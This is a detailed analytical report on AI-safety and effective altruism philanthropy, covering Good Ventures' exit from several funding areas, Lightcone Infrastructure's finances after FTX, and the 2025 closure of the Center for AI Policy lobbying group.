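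Responsibility explains the exclusion of the rationality community better than limited attention does, because it explains why Moskovitz wanted to avoid certain people and institutions, not just a subject. It explains the other exits less well, because shrimp welfare and digital minds research did not obviously give a platform to anyone he loathed, and he said he saw digital minds as "within the circle of moral concern". When another participant suggested that his main motive was to stop funding things he did not endorse, Moskovitz replied that this described some of what was going on but not everything.

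### Fear of political retribution

In the same reply, Moskovitz gave "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" as an example of a burden he was willing to bear. He called the work "a stressful side hustle we have this year" and said it was neither new nor, arguably, part of effective altruism. It was a presidential election year, and a commenter in the forum thread *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes* later mentioned how much Moskovitz had supported Kamala Harris's campaign.

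He gave his political work as an example of something he believed in enough to accept the consequences. He did not write that he had cut grants that might provoke politicians, and his political work was not among the areas that Good Ventures was known to be leaving. Fear of retribution may explain why he had less energy for other controversies in 2024, but it does little to explain which areas he chose to leave, since no politician seems to have been threatening him over insects or digital minds at the time.

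The restriction on right-of-centre AI policy advocacy is the only exclusion with an obvious political side, and fear of retribution probably doesn't explain it either. A donor worried about Republican anger could benefit from supporting conservative groups, which could defend the donor or at least make the grants look less partisan. Moskovitz may have been reluctant to fund advocacy by people whose wider politics he opposed, which would make this another case of responsibility. This is a guess, since neither he nor Open Philanthropy gave a reason for the restriction in the discussion.

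### Why an intermediary would not shield the donor

If Moskovitz thought the excluded work was valuable, he could in principle have paid someone else to fund it. One forum user suggested that Good Ventures give one large sum, with no conditions, to a legally independent regranter, an organisation that distributes money from a larger donor. The regranter could spend the money quickly and close, or pay it out over many years. If it funded something strange, Good Ventures could say that it had no control over the decision.

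Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed the same thing. His team had told him, "politely and quite correctly", that it was naive to expect critics to accept such an answer. He wrote that the world saw Good Ventures as responsible for whatever followed from its grants, "regardless of who made intermediate decisions".

As evidence, Moskovitz cited the hostility he and Tuna faced in San Francisco over the district attorney Chesa Boudin, because of an unrelated 2019 grant to a group that later backed Boudin. Moskovitz wrote that he had not voted for Boudin, and had not voted at all in the recall election that decided whether Boudin kept his job. Explaining this in public, he wrote, "did not substantially change the narrative".

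This is Moskovitz's own account, and he did not name the group. If it is accurate, it supports his argument quite well, because an endowed regranter would actually be spending his money on the controversial project. Critics would then have a better case against him than they had over Boudin.

But a single case cannot show how much an intermediary helps on average. Moskovitz and Tuna were well-known rich people in a bitter local dispute, and Open Philanthropy had made other grants for criminal justice reform, which may have made the accusation easier to believe. An intermediary could also be worth having even if it only reduced the blame. Moskovitz conceded something similar when he wrote that spreading risky grants across several funders "mitigates some of them, some of the time".

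Habryka agreed that an endowment would leave Good Ventures "reputationally on the hook". He also disliked hiding support behind extra layers, which he thought did wider harm and damaged trust. Still, he had advocated an endowment for years because it would create a truly independent funder. He thought the remaining risk to Moskovitz's reputation was not a good altruistic argument against it, though he granted that it was Moskovitz's money. Moskovitz was still sympathetic and thought they might return to the idea "in some years" if it became impossible to attract enough other donors, but Habryka thought it was already too late.

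Limited attention alone cannot explain why Moskovitz did not create an endowment. Setting one up would have required a big decision at the start but very little of his time afterwards. He would have expected it to keep taking up his time only if he thought he would be blamed for the regranter's choices or feel responsible for them.

An endowment would also have taken away Moskovitz's say over how his own money was spent, while still leaving him with the blame. He was prepared to have less say over other people's money. He hoped that new donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him, and wrote that he would be happy to leave its board. "But I do want agency over our grants", he added.

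### Whether leaving these areas reduced the exposure

Another forum user pointed out that most, and perhaps all, of the previous year's bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures would continue to fund. The coverage the user found was mainly about AI risk, FTX and billionaire philanthropy, so a donor who only wanted to avoid bad press would have cut AI policy first. A commenter who knew the animal welfare field thought that work on wild animals and shrimp had not run into public relations trouble, although people saw it as risky.

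Moskovitz agreed that there would "definitely still be a lot of negative attention", but said he came from "the 'less is less' school of PR". He seems to mean that a donor who can't avoid all criticism can still reduce the number of things to criticise. Dropping an area that had not yet attracted criticism helps only if it would have attracted some later.

People disagreed about how likely digital minds research was to damage a funder's reputation. One participant reported that even his highly educated friends found it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems. He could easily imagine an article about rich people in Silicon Valley putting a hobby ahead of millions of minds already suffering. Habryka would have been "very surprised" if digital minds research, of all things, turned out to do such damage. He thought people could make any project sound bad by distorting it, so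 an imagined headline was a poor guide to the actual risk. Neither had much evidence beyond his own impressions.

Later events give each side some support. The accusation in the 2026 White House memo that effective altruists prefer "shrimp over families" suggests that Moskovitz was right to expect trouble from the movement's more unusual causes. But Good Ventures had left shrimp welfare two years earlier. Leaving may have made it harder to blame him personally, but it did not protect the movement from the accusation, and the movement's brand was one of his stated concerns.

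Habryka also thought Moskovitz was ignoring the benefits of unusual ideas. He claimed that "weirder" projects had brought in a substantial share of the money from other donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. His examples were LessWrong, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and research on wild animals, decision theory and uploading human minds to computers. He expected that without such work, fewer talented people would join the field and fewer donors would support it.

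Moskovitz found it "pretty counterintuitive" that the three men would not have been involved without Open Philanthropy. He suspected that a different approach might have attracted a much larger group of donors. He had watched the movement become "less and less appealing to other funders", and believed this was related to the problems he was having. He told Habryka that his own departure should count as evidence about how attractive these ideas were, and Habryka agreed that it was some evidence.

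Habryka and Moskovitz were partly arguing about different claims. Unusual ideas could have drawn Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb to the field even if Open Philanthropy's grants for those ideas had no influence on them. Habryka's examples also have a selection problem, because the donors who came are known, while those who were put off may never have told anybody. Moskovitz's claim about a larger group of donors is just as hard to verify, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

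Habryka had two other arguments against giving much weight to criticism. He thought a donor who visibly gives way to threats against his reputation would receive more of them, and so have a more unpleasant life. He also pointed out that billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without losing much influence over anything else, and concluded that they could make grants without explaining or defending each one. The comparison is weak, because yacht owners don't usually claim to be altruists, and that claim made Wytham Abbey so easy to mock.

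Moskovitz's preferred remedy, having more donors, also drew doubts. The participant who expected new donors to be less careful of the movement's image noted that journalists already described Lightcone's venue as an effective altruist one, whether or not Open Philanthropy paid for it. The participant accepted that having several donors would spread the blame, and saw some value in keeping Good Ventures as a funder that both was and seemed "reasonable and sane". Moskovitz hoped that whoever took on digital minds would provide money and "also engage with the intellectual and comms work".

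### Later evidence about his reasons

In March 2025, Ozzie Gooen asked for more clarity about the relationship between effective altruism and Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz replied that it was very hard to hold the community accountable, and that he could withhold funding only "after the fact, and at great community reputational cost". Refusing a grant could therefore also harm his reputation, but among effective altruists. He had already written in 2024 that when he worried about giving people more material to attack him with, he "actually meant attacks from EAs". He would have done better to keep the grants if he had mainly wanted effective altruists to like him, so the reputational explanation makes sense only if he cared more about people outside the movement.

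Moskovitz complained in the same comment that he couldn't stop the "EA (or two?)" who seemed to have joined DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, as it dismantled the US foreign aid agency. He added that people on the social network Bluesky blamed effective altruists for the whole thing. Gooen took this to mean that such criticism was important to Moskovitz, and suggested that if avoiding it affected Open Philanthropy's decisions, it would help to say so clearly. Another user called that reading "quite a stretch". Moskovitz answered that he did not plan to discuss the matter further or take part in the forum any more.

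Good Ventures reopened several areas that October, but this does not settle the argument. By then other donors were funding digital minds research and could share the work of explaining it, which fits what Moskovitz had asked for in 2024. But a donor concerned about its reputation would have made the same change if the subject had become more respectable. Good Ventures also became more open to right-of-centre AI policy work while Trump was in office, when fear of retribution should have been stronger, which is further evidence that such fear had not caused the restriction.

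The reopening apparently did not include the rationality community. More donors or a better public image for AI welfare would not have changed Moskovitz's mind about paying for platforms whose guests he loathed. His sense of responsibility is therefore the most likely explanation for that community's exclusion, which seems to have lasted longer than the others.

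## Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong

Lightcone Infrastructure is the best-documented case of an organisation that lost Good Ventures funding because the funder excluded rationality community building. Its director, Oliver Habryka, has published its accounts in long fundraising appeals, arguing that its former funders stopped for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its work. Almost all the figures come from Lightcone, which released most of them while asking readers for money.

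Lightcone's oldest project is LessWrong. Habryka wrote in *lightcone infrastructure* that the site was basically dead by 2016 and that he decided to rebuild it the following year. His team also built the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers publish technical work on AI safety. Its other large project is Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley, California. In a late 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that it had bought the property, a hotel, for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Interest on the mortgage is $1 million a year. Habryka had never planned for Lighthaven to break even, because donations were plentiful when the project began and FTX was encouraging him to expand aggressively.

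### How much it lost

Lightcone had three main funders in 2022: the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. By late 2024 Habryka estimated, "speaking extremely roughly", that one sixth of their funding was left. His estimate treats each funder as a third of the total:

| Funder | Share in 2022 | Share left | Reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | 1/3 | 0 | FTX collapsed |
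| Open Philanthropy | 1/3 | 0 | Good Ventures excluded rationality community building |
| SFF | 1/3 | 1/6 | Half of future grants go towards repaying an advance for the FTX settlement |

The three shares were probably not exactly equal, and the estimate assumes that SFF would otherwise have kept giving as before. SFF could not easily make up the difference. About half of the people who choose its grants have historically had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone, often because they are friends with its staff.

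Over the same period Lightcone's spending fell by just over 60%, from $8 million a year to $3 million. If the three funders had paid for all of the $8 million, a sixth of it would be about $1.3 million, and Lightcone would have had to find another $1.7 million a year elsewhere. But $8 million is probably a poor baseline, because it seems to include part of the cost of renovating Lighthaven. By Habryka's figures, Lightcone spent an average of only about $2.3 million a year between 2020 and early 2023, excluding construction, so its everyday work may have shrunk much less than its total spending.

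The staff still covered some of the shortfall themselves. In late 2024 Habryka told a reader that salaries had averaged half their normal level over the previous six to eight months. He had given up his own pay entirely and donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023.

### The FTX settlement

Habryka said Lightcone received about $4 million in grants from FTX, all in 2022, and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. The FTX estate wanted about $5 million. The extra $1 million was a deposit FTX put up for a property sale, which closed a week before the bankruptcy. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned this money, and the title company was still holding it because nobody at FTX had been there to take it back.

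Lightcone offered the FTX estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had. The estate refused without making a counter-offer, and sued. One forum user asked why Lightcone had not returned the money voluntarily, since FTX might have obtained it by fraud. Another pointed out that the charity had got some useful work out of the grants, while FTX's victims had got nothing. Habryka replied that he would probably have returned the money if he could, but that Lightcone had run out of cash by early 2023. He also admitted that he had ignored some of the estate's messages on the advice of several lawyers, and said he had come to think this advice was "kind of a mistake".

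By December 2024 Lightcone had settled for $1.7 million. This was about 43% of the $4 million FTX had given, though Habryka described it as around half. Legal fees took another 15%, or about $600,000, bringing the total to about $2.3 million, more than three times Lightcone's original offer.

Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of whatever SFF recommends for Lightcone until the withheld money adds up to $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommended grants. The other $410,000 of the advance was in effect a gift.

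Habryka had also asked Open Philanthropy in 2023 for money to return to FTX's creditors, and it declined. If he was right that Open Philanthropy had helped Effective Ventures settle, it treated the two charities differently well before Good Ventures announced its exits. A simple explanation is that Lightcone was asking for a new grant, while Effective Ventures wanted permission to use money it already had, though Open Philanthropy may instead have preferred to stay out of Lightcone's dispute.

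### How it replaced the money

Individual donors kept Lightcone open in 2023. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank. It asked the public for $3 million, partly to cover an interest payment it had persuaded its lender to postpone.

In its next appeal, in December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the previous one had raised just over $2 million. About 600 people gave an average of roughly $3,000 each. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 then allowed Lightcone to make the postponed payment without another loan. Habryka did not expect the EA Infrastructure Fund to give again, because it was getting new leaders who he thought would be more averse to "reputational associations" with Lightcone.

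Lighthaven also earned more than he had projected, with revenue of around $1.8 million in 2024 instead of about $1 million, against costs of $2.6 million including interest. In 2025 revenue rose to about $3.2 million and costs to $3.6 million, which halved the shortfall to $400,000. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects needed $1.7 million in donations that year, and the postponed interest was another $1 million. Together with the shortfall, this came to $3.1 million, almost exactly what donors gave.

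The December 2025 appeal asked for about $2 million to continue at the same level, with a target of $3 million. Lightcone had less than a month of funding left. Habryka wrote that if Lightcone could not secure $1.4 million in donations or firm pledges, he expected to close the organisation and start selling Lighthaven. SFF agreed to add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million. The rate would have been 25% without the deduction for the FTX advance.

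By June 2026, Lightcone's page on the donation site Every.org showed $1,457,155 raised towards $2 million, only $57,000 more than Lightcone needed to avoid closing. The total may be higher, because large donors could give by other routes and the counter may leave out SFF's contribution. *my 2025 donations so far*, a forum post by someone who gave Lightcone $100,000, reports that SFF would match gifts until the end of March 2026, so most of the money had probably arrived by June. Lightcone does not seem to have published a final figure.

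Lightcone survived the year. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had supplied about $1.2 million of Lighthaven's revenue in 2025 but moved its 2026 summer programme to its own building. Several dozen social media creators were to spend July at Lighthaven learning about AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431*. Lightcone's writing residency, Inkhaven, was running again late in the year, as Alexander, one of its mentors, mentioned in *Open Thread 462*. These bookings give little indication of how much money Lightcone had.

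### Whether reputation explains the loss

Habryka estimates that Lightcone lost five sixths of its 2022 funding. FTX had provided a third of that funding, and Tallinn is withholding another sixth because of the settlement. Together these make up three fifths of the loss. Good Ventures' exit accounts for the other two fifths, so the foundation's concern for its reputation could explain at most that share. Much of the fall in spending also came in 2023, before Good Ventures announced any exits, although Habryka believes Moskovitz's attitude was already changing by then.

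Even two fifths may be too much, because Open Philanthropy might have reduced its support anyway. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, wrote that because of Good Ventures' exit, Open Philanthropy "didn't reach a decision" on whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give. He was not sure what Open Philanthropy would have decided. Lightcone reprinted his comment in its 2025 appeal.

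Rose did think that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023 on what had helped them do useful work. From the first survey, it estimated that LessWrong had cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Rose warned that the method was rough and did not capture harm well, partly because Open Philanthropy invited people it already thought were doing promising work. He suspected that extra money would achieve less at LessWrong than at many other grantees, because its users write most of the content for free. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects, including Lighthaven.

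His comment supports Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy did not drop Lightcone for doing poor work, but not the stronger claim, which Habryka makes in both appeals, that nearly everyone who has looked seriously at Lightcone considers it highly cost-effective. Habryka has an obvious reason to emphasise the funders' other constraints, since readers would be less willing to replace a funder that had left out of disappointment.

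A large gift by Moskovitz in 2026 makes reputation a less convincing explanation for his own decision. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thanks him for $10 million. MIRI is one of the rationality community's oldest institutions, and LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, works there. It argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Lightcone helped promote its 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

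Moskovitz probably wouldn't have given to MIRI if he mainly feared looking alarmist or being linked to rationalists. The gift makes more sense if he objects to paying for platforms whose speakers he can't choose. MIRI mostly presents its own staff's arguments, while Lightcone runs a website and a venue that thousands of other people use. But warnings about AI had become much more respectable by 2026, so the gift is weaker evidence of how he weighed reputation in 2024.

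### The Manifest conference

The best-known controversy over Lightcone's choice of guests concerned Manifest, a prediction market festival held at Lighthaven on 7–9 June 2024. Some people objected to the views of several invited speakers. The Guardian then published a critical report that covered the speakers and the FTX estate's claim for about $5 million.

The report appeared on 16 June, two days after Berger posted Good Ventures' statement, so it can't have caused the decision. The conference preceded the statement by only about a week, and Good Ventures had notified the affected grantees before the statement was posted, so it had probably decided before the conference opened. But an earlier Manifest took place at Lighthaven in 2023, so Moskovitz could have known about the organisers' approach to guests for some time.

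Manifest's organisers, not Lightcone, chose the speakers, but Lightcone did more than rent out the venue. Austin Chen, one of the organisers, credited Habryka's team with helping him turn the festival from an idea into "a runaway hit". The Guardian's report was the sort of coverage a cautious donor would have expected. Journalists could have linked Good Ventures to both the speakers and FTX's money if it had still been funding Lightcone that week.

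In the comments on the 2025 appeal, Habryka defended Lighthaven's openness much as he had defended LessWrong's, writing that he did not exclude people merely because he disagreed with them. By then the complaint was about a different kind of guest, Sam Altman, whose talk at a Lighthaven event had upset some people who thought they had donated to a place that opposed what OpenAI was doing.

### Other reasons not to fund Lightcone

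Mikhail Samin, who once donated to Lightcone, recommended against giving to it. He wrote that he knew people who regretted their donations after learning more about Lightcone's policies. He quoted Habryka as saying in 2024 that he would rent to teams from AI companies at "a fair price (and maybe somewhat more as a tax)". Habryka replied that his policy had not changed and that he would charge a very large premium for an event whose main effect was to speed up dangerous AI. Samin thought donors should have been able to learn about this policy before giving. He also accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals. Other donors judge Habryka very differently. The $100,000 gift in *my 2025 donations so far* was "largely motivated" by respect for his thinking and judgement.

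Several critics thought Lightcone spent too much. One argued that a website of LessWrong's size could run on a tenth of the budget, or even a hundredth. Hosting and software cost only about $120,000 a year, but Lightcone budgeted $1.4 million for its six core staff, who split their time between LessWrong and other work. Habryka answered that LessWrong is complex software and that its predecessor declined quickly once nobody was developing it. He also cited the work of moderation, which had grown as people submitted more AI-written posts. The critics may underestimate these costs, but a donor who only wants to keep the archive online could reasonably balk at paying for the rest.

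Such a donor cannot fund LessWrong alone. Habryka conceded that this was a problem but didn't see how earmarking would solve it, since Lightcone could move its other money around. Donors also disagreed about which part to support. One reader valued Lighthaven but believed that LessWrong encouraged groupthink, while others wanted to support LessWrong but worried that the venue's mortgage would hurt the website.

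Another evaluator liked Lightcone but preferred policy work, and explained why with invented numbers. In the example, there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes each of them 20% better, so a donation to Lightcone is worth two points. If good policy work is worth five, it is the better choice, even though Lightcone beats the average safety organisation. This is a disagreement about priorities, so changing Lightcone's public image would not affect it.

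A donor who had given $100,000 the year before declined to give again because they were unenthusiastic about Lightcone's newer projects. One was a website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win more elections. The donor noticed that the site thanked many people but did not mention Lightcone. The report's team had also asked Lightcone to publish a disclaimer saying that hiring it did not imply support for its other activities or philosophical views. The donor thought it unwise for Lightcone to work so hard for people unwilling to be associated with it.

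Even some supporters worried about how Lightcone affected the reputation of others. One man, who had just given $10,000 with his wife, suggested that the world's response to AI might depend on whether politicians associated the danger with "esteemed professors" or with "nerdy weirdos like many of us here". He wrote that the second association might do more harm than all the good Lightcone had done. He gave anyway because he thought the organisation was honest and the long-run effects were too hard to predict.

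## The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) organisation in Washington that tried to persuade Congress to pass binding safety rules for advanced AI. It ran out of money in mid-2025, about two years after it started. Unlike Lightcone, it got a decision from Open Philanthropy, which considered its application over several months and turned it down.

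Most of what is known about the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) comes from two former employees. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, published an appeal for money in May 2025. It became the first post in a seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which argues that AI safety donors should pay for much more lobbying. Tristan Williams, a research fellow, wrote his own account after CAIP closed. Both wanted donors to fund more advocacy, but they disagreed about why CAIP had failed to raise money.

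### What it did

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe, who had joined as legislative director, took on management, hiring and fundraising while still writing the group's proposed law. CAIP averaged about six full-time-equivalent staff and reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025.

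The proposed law was the Responsible AI Act, a model bill that members of Congress could introduce or borrow from. It amounted to a licensing system for the most advanced AI models. Before releasing one, a developer would have to have a private auditor check it for catastrophic risks. A small new government office, with special powers to recruit technical experts, would review the audit and could block the release if it was not satisfied.

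The bill would also have required wholesalers to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, and the largest data centres to check who their customers were. The federal government could sue developers over major security risks, and groups of people could sue if an AI disaster had caused them at least $1 billion in damage. Officials could intervene at once if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post in Green-Lowe's series, puts the cost of CAIP's policies at about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million for the government.

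CAIP asked for mandatory audits rather than a ban or a pause on building superhuman AI. Green-Lowe wrote that congressional staff responded to the idea of a ban or a pause with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, but when he proposed mandatory audits, they invited him back to meet more senior people. In April 2025, CAIP revised the bill to appeal to Republicans, making it rely more on private auditors and less on government officials.

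In its two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff. Its eight briefings, on subjects such as AI in education, cybersecurity and the workforce, reached more than 150 staffers. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the risks of AI, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour touring the exhibits.

### What is known about its effect

CAIP's best claim to influence is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. According to Green-Lowe, the edits did things like give a safety office more power or protect the financial independence of safety officials. He would not name the offices because doing so would seriously breach Washington norms, so outsiders can't compare the drafts. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed, perhaps rightly, on an unusually unproductive Congress.

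Other evidence is public but weaker. Three offices quoted CAIP in press releases about bills it had endorsed. CAIP was also the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million developing customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed for election, later wrote to AI chief executives about their voluntary security commitments. Some of his wording echoed CAIP's survey of candidates, but he might have written the letter without CAIP's influence.

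Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. But even if all 406 meetings had taken place in CAIP's second year, when most of them did, quarterly meetings would have covered only about 100 people. Congress has 535 members and, by his count, about 250 committees and subcommittees. CAIP's two lobbyists probably kept in touch with a core of interested offices, which is a sensible way to work but gave them a fairly narrow reach.

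He also credited CAIP with helping to turn press coverage of AI safety advocates from suspicion to support. Someone who reviewed Williams's draft suggested another explanation, that journalists had turned their attention to the AI industry once it became clear that the industry had more influence than the advocates. Williams found this fairly convincing. But hostile articles about safety donors continued through 2025 and 2026.

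Williams said of CAIP's impact that "we don't really know". Like Green-Lowe, he saw CAIP's work as preparation. If an AI disaster suddenly made Congress want to act, CAIP would have a finished bill and know the right people. Green-Lowe thought advocates had wasted such an opportunity in the spring of 2023 because they had neither. Even a donor who accepted this reasoning could not tell whether CAIP was the right group for the job until a crisis came.

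### From easy money to refusals

CAIP raised money easily at first. Green-Lowe wrote that in 2024 several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours finding and recruiting a new employee, and about one hour raising the money to pay that person for a year. Jaan Tallinn was among CAIP's funders. At least one funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, turned CAIP down early on, sending a form letter in March 2024.

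In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures all turned it down, and Green-Lowe also listed MIRI and Scott Alexander among those he had asked without success. He failed to get money from the Long-Term Future Fund partly because his March 2025 email to its manager went to spam.

CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, nearly all of it for pay and health insurance. When Green-Lowe published his appeal in May, CAIP had about $150,000 left, and he expected to lay off the whole team at the end of the month unless it raised more. He saw no good way to shrink the team, arguing that the two lobbyists needed policy experts, organisers and a communications director to support them because congressional offices had asked pointed questions about whom CAIP represented and whom it had consulted.

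He listed five possible sources of money, but they would barely cover the year even if all five gave close to the most he could reasonably hope for. SFF grants would probably not arrive until September or October. He was still writing his series in June, and by the end of it CAIP had ceased operations.

### What donors told Green-Lowe

Green-Lowe wrote in his appeal that none of the funders had been able to share any specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some told him other opportunities looked more promising, others said politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and others said third parties had advised them against CAIP.

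Green-Lowe published several of the replies in the last post of his series. Open Philanthropy wrote that it thought highly of CAIP's policy thinking but had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes" and did not find its lobbying record strong enough. It also wrote that its bar for 501(c)(4) groups was especially high, because "heightened sensitivities" and less favourable tax treatment made money for them scarce. Green-Lowe apparently had this letter before he wrote his appeal, since he places Open Philanthropy's final decision shortly before a hire it made in April. He seems to have thought its criticisms were not specific enough to count. They were vague, but doubts about political skill are a serious criticism of a lobbying group.

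Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that there were better opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The only reason Macroscopic gave was that it had consulted its advisers. One of the people who recommend SFF's grants told CAIP that they were not a Washington insider and were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

If several funders asked the same few people in Washington about CAIP, one person's poor opinion could have led to several refusals that looked independent. Green-Lowe's belief that CAIP's reputation among funders had "quietly plummeted" is consistent with this. But a donor may listen to gossip about an applicant without fearing for its own reputation.

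A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought CAIP was confusing the problem of unreliable AI with the danger that AI would wipe out humanity, and that it might give up its honesty to gain influence. His worry was the opposite of a donor's fear of looking alarmist. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP had openly stated its fear of human extinction, but the manager did not respond to them directly.

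### Fear of bad press

The suggestion that press coverage scared donors away comes from a comment under Green-Lowe's appeal. The commenter, who worked in government relations and respected CAIP's team, wrote that there had been an effective effort to tie advocacy groups to their funders, and mentioned Politico. They said they did not know whether this had affected any funder's decision. Another commenter then treated the suggestion as fact and criticised donors for "buckling under the pressure".

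The timing counts against this explanation. Politico's main reports on the donors appeared in October 2023 and February 2024, and the second named CAIP, yet Green-Lowe remembers 2024 as the year when money was easy to raise. Donors may have become nervous later, perhaps after Trump's election, but then the articles were probably not the main cause.

The phrase "heightened sensitivities" in Open Philanthropy's letter is better evidence, though Open Philanthropy did not explain there whose sensitivities these were or what they concerned. They could have been about bad press, appearing to take sides between the parties, or political retribution. Open Philanthropy used the phrase about 501(c)(4) groups in general, so it suggests broad caution about lobbying but is little evidence of any fear of being linked to CAIP in particular.

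### Fear of polarising the issue

Apart from any concern for their own reputations, donors may have feared that lobbying would make AI safety a partisan issue. One commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that this had already happened. According to the commenter, advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them, and this alone had made Republicans hostile to ideas that used to be fairly neutral.

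Green-Lowe partly agreed. He thought it had been careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported. But the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks, and were waiting to see what position the Trump administration would take. He believed that advocates could avoid polarising the issue by endorsing bills with sponsors from both parties and hiring from both, and that about four hours of training would teach most people to stop making comparisons with global warming and COVID. CAIP's lobbying staff included a former aide to a Republican congressman and a former aide to a Democratic congresswoman.

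*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* also responds to Anton Leicht, who warned that a badly timed campaign can strengthen the opposition. If even California would not enact a fairly minimal AI safety bill, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for such laws was weak. Green-Lowe replied that waiting would also hurt advocates, because people would doubt the sincerity of those who warned of disaster for years without proposing a law.

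Williams took the fear of backfiring seriously and had often asked himself whether CAIP was making the issue more partisan. He was less convinced by the concern that CAIP took up time congressional staff might have given to better advocates. He thought both concerns had led funders to demand more of advocacy groups than of other applicants. That is plausible, but he did not link either concern to a particular funder's decision about CAIP, and none of the replies that Green-Lowe published mentions polarisation.

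### A preference for research

Green-Lowe himself thought that grantmakers favour research because most of them used to do it. He counted the staff of organisations working on AI policy in the United States and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He then looked up the people who evaluate AI safety grants at five large funders and found only one person who had definitely worked in political advocacy for several years. After giving partial credit to people with less experience, he counted the equivalent of 5 political experts and 19 researchers.

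These figures are rough because Green-Lowe relied on websites and LinkedIn profiles and made what he called snap judgements about some people. Still, they suggest the funders had little political experience. Williams relayed a best guess that about 2.5% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, though he thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

Advocacy's low share of funding doesn't show that CAIP lost its funding because of a bias towards research, since it could also mean that few good advocacy groups apply. The theory also doesn't explain the timing, because grantmakers presumably had no more political experience in 2024, when CAIP was raising money easily. Some funders were even starting to correct the imbalance. Green-Lowe acknowledged that Open Philanthropy hired a policy expert in April 2025 and that Longview was advertising for one in June.

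He sent drafts of his last two posts to the five funders a week before publishing them. Several people corrected errors, but by his account nobody explained how a funder could judge political work without political experts on its staff. One grant manager warned that public complaints like his could make such experts harder to recruit.

Green-Lowe also wanted funders to publish formal criteria and score applicants against them. A grantmaker objected that a lobbying group judged by its number of meetings could fill its calendar with staffers who had little influence. Green-Lowe answered that funders could score the quality of the meetings too. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that cost-effectiveness was so difficult to estimate accurately that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best judgement. Judgement leaves room for the bias that Green-Lowe suspected, but it also lets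 a grantmaker notice weaknesses that a points system would miss. A rejected applicant can't easily tell whether the cause was bias or a real weakness.

### Tax rules and ties to AI companies

Legal obstacles made it harder for CAIP to replace lost funding. In its letter, Open Philanthropy cited the tax treatment of 501(c)(4) groups as one reason money for them was scarce, and SFF had recently announced limits on its grants to such groups. CAIP was setting up a partner charity that could take tax-deductible donations, but IRS delays were holding up a donor's pledge to it. But CAIP had the same tax status in 2024, so apart from SFF's new limits, these obstacles don't explain why it later lost funding.

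A commenter also suggested that donors with investments in AI companies might avoid funding groups that could slow those companies down. The commenter was not confident that this had affected CAIP, and noted that Tallinn had funded CAIP despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

### The group's own failings

When Williams began writing his account, he assumed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. Several people who knew the funding world then told him that CAIP's difficulties came mainly from its own shortcomings, and he came to give its mistakes more weight. He still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high.

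The mistake he heard about most was hiring too quickly. CAIP had put people in jobs that did not suit them, and it lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation fixed only some of these problems. People at CAIP also disagreed about how to pursue its mission, which contributed to two founding team members leaving early. Williams wrote that he wouldn't blame a funder for counting this against the group.

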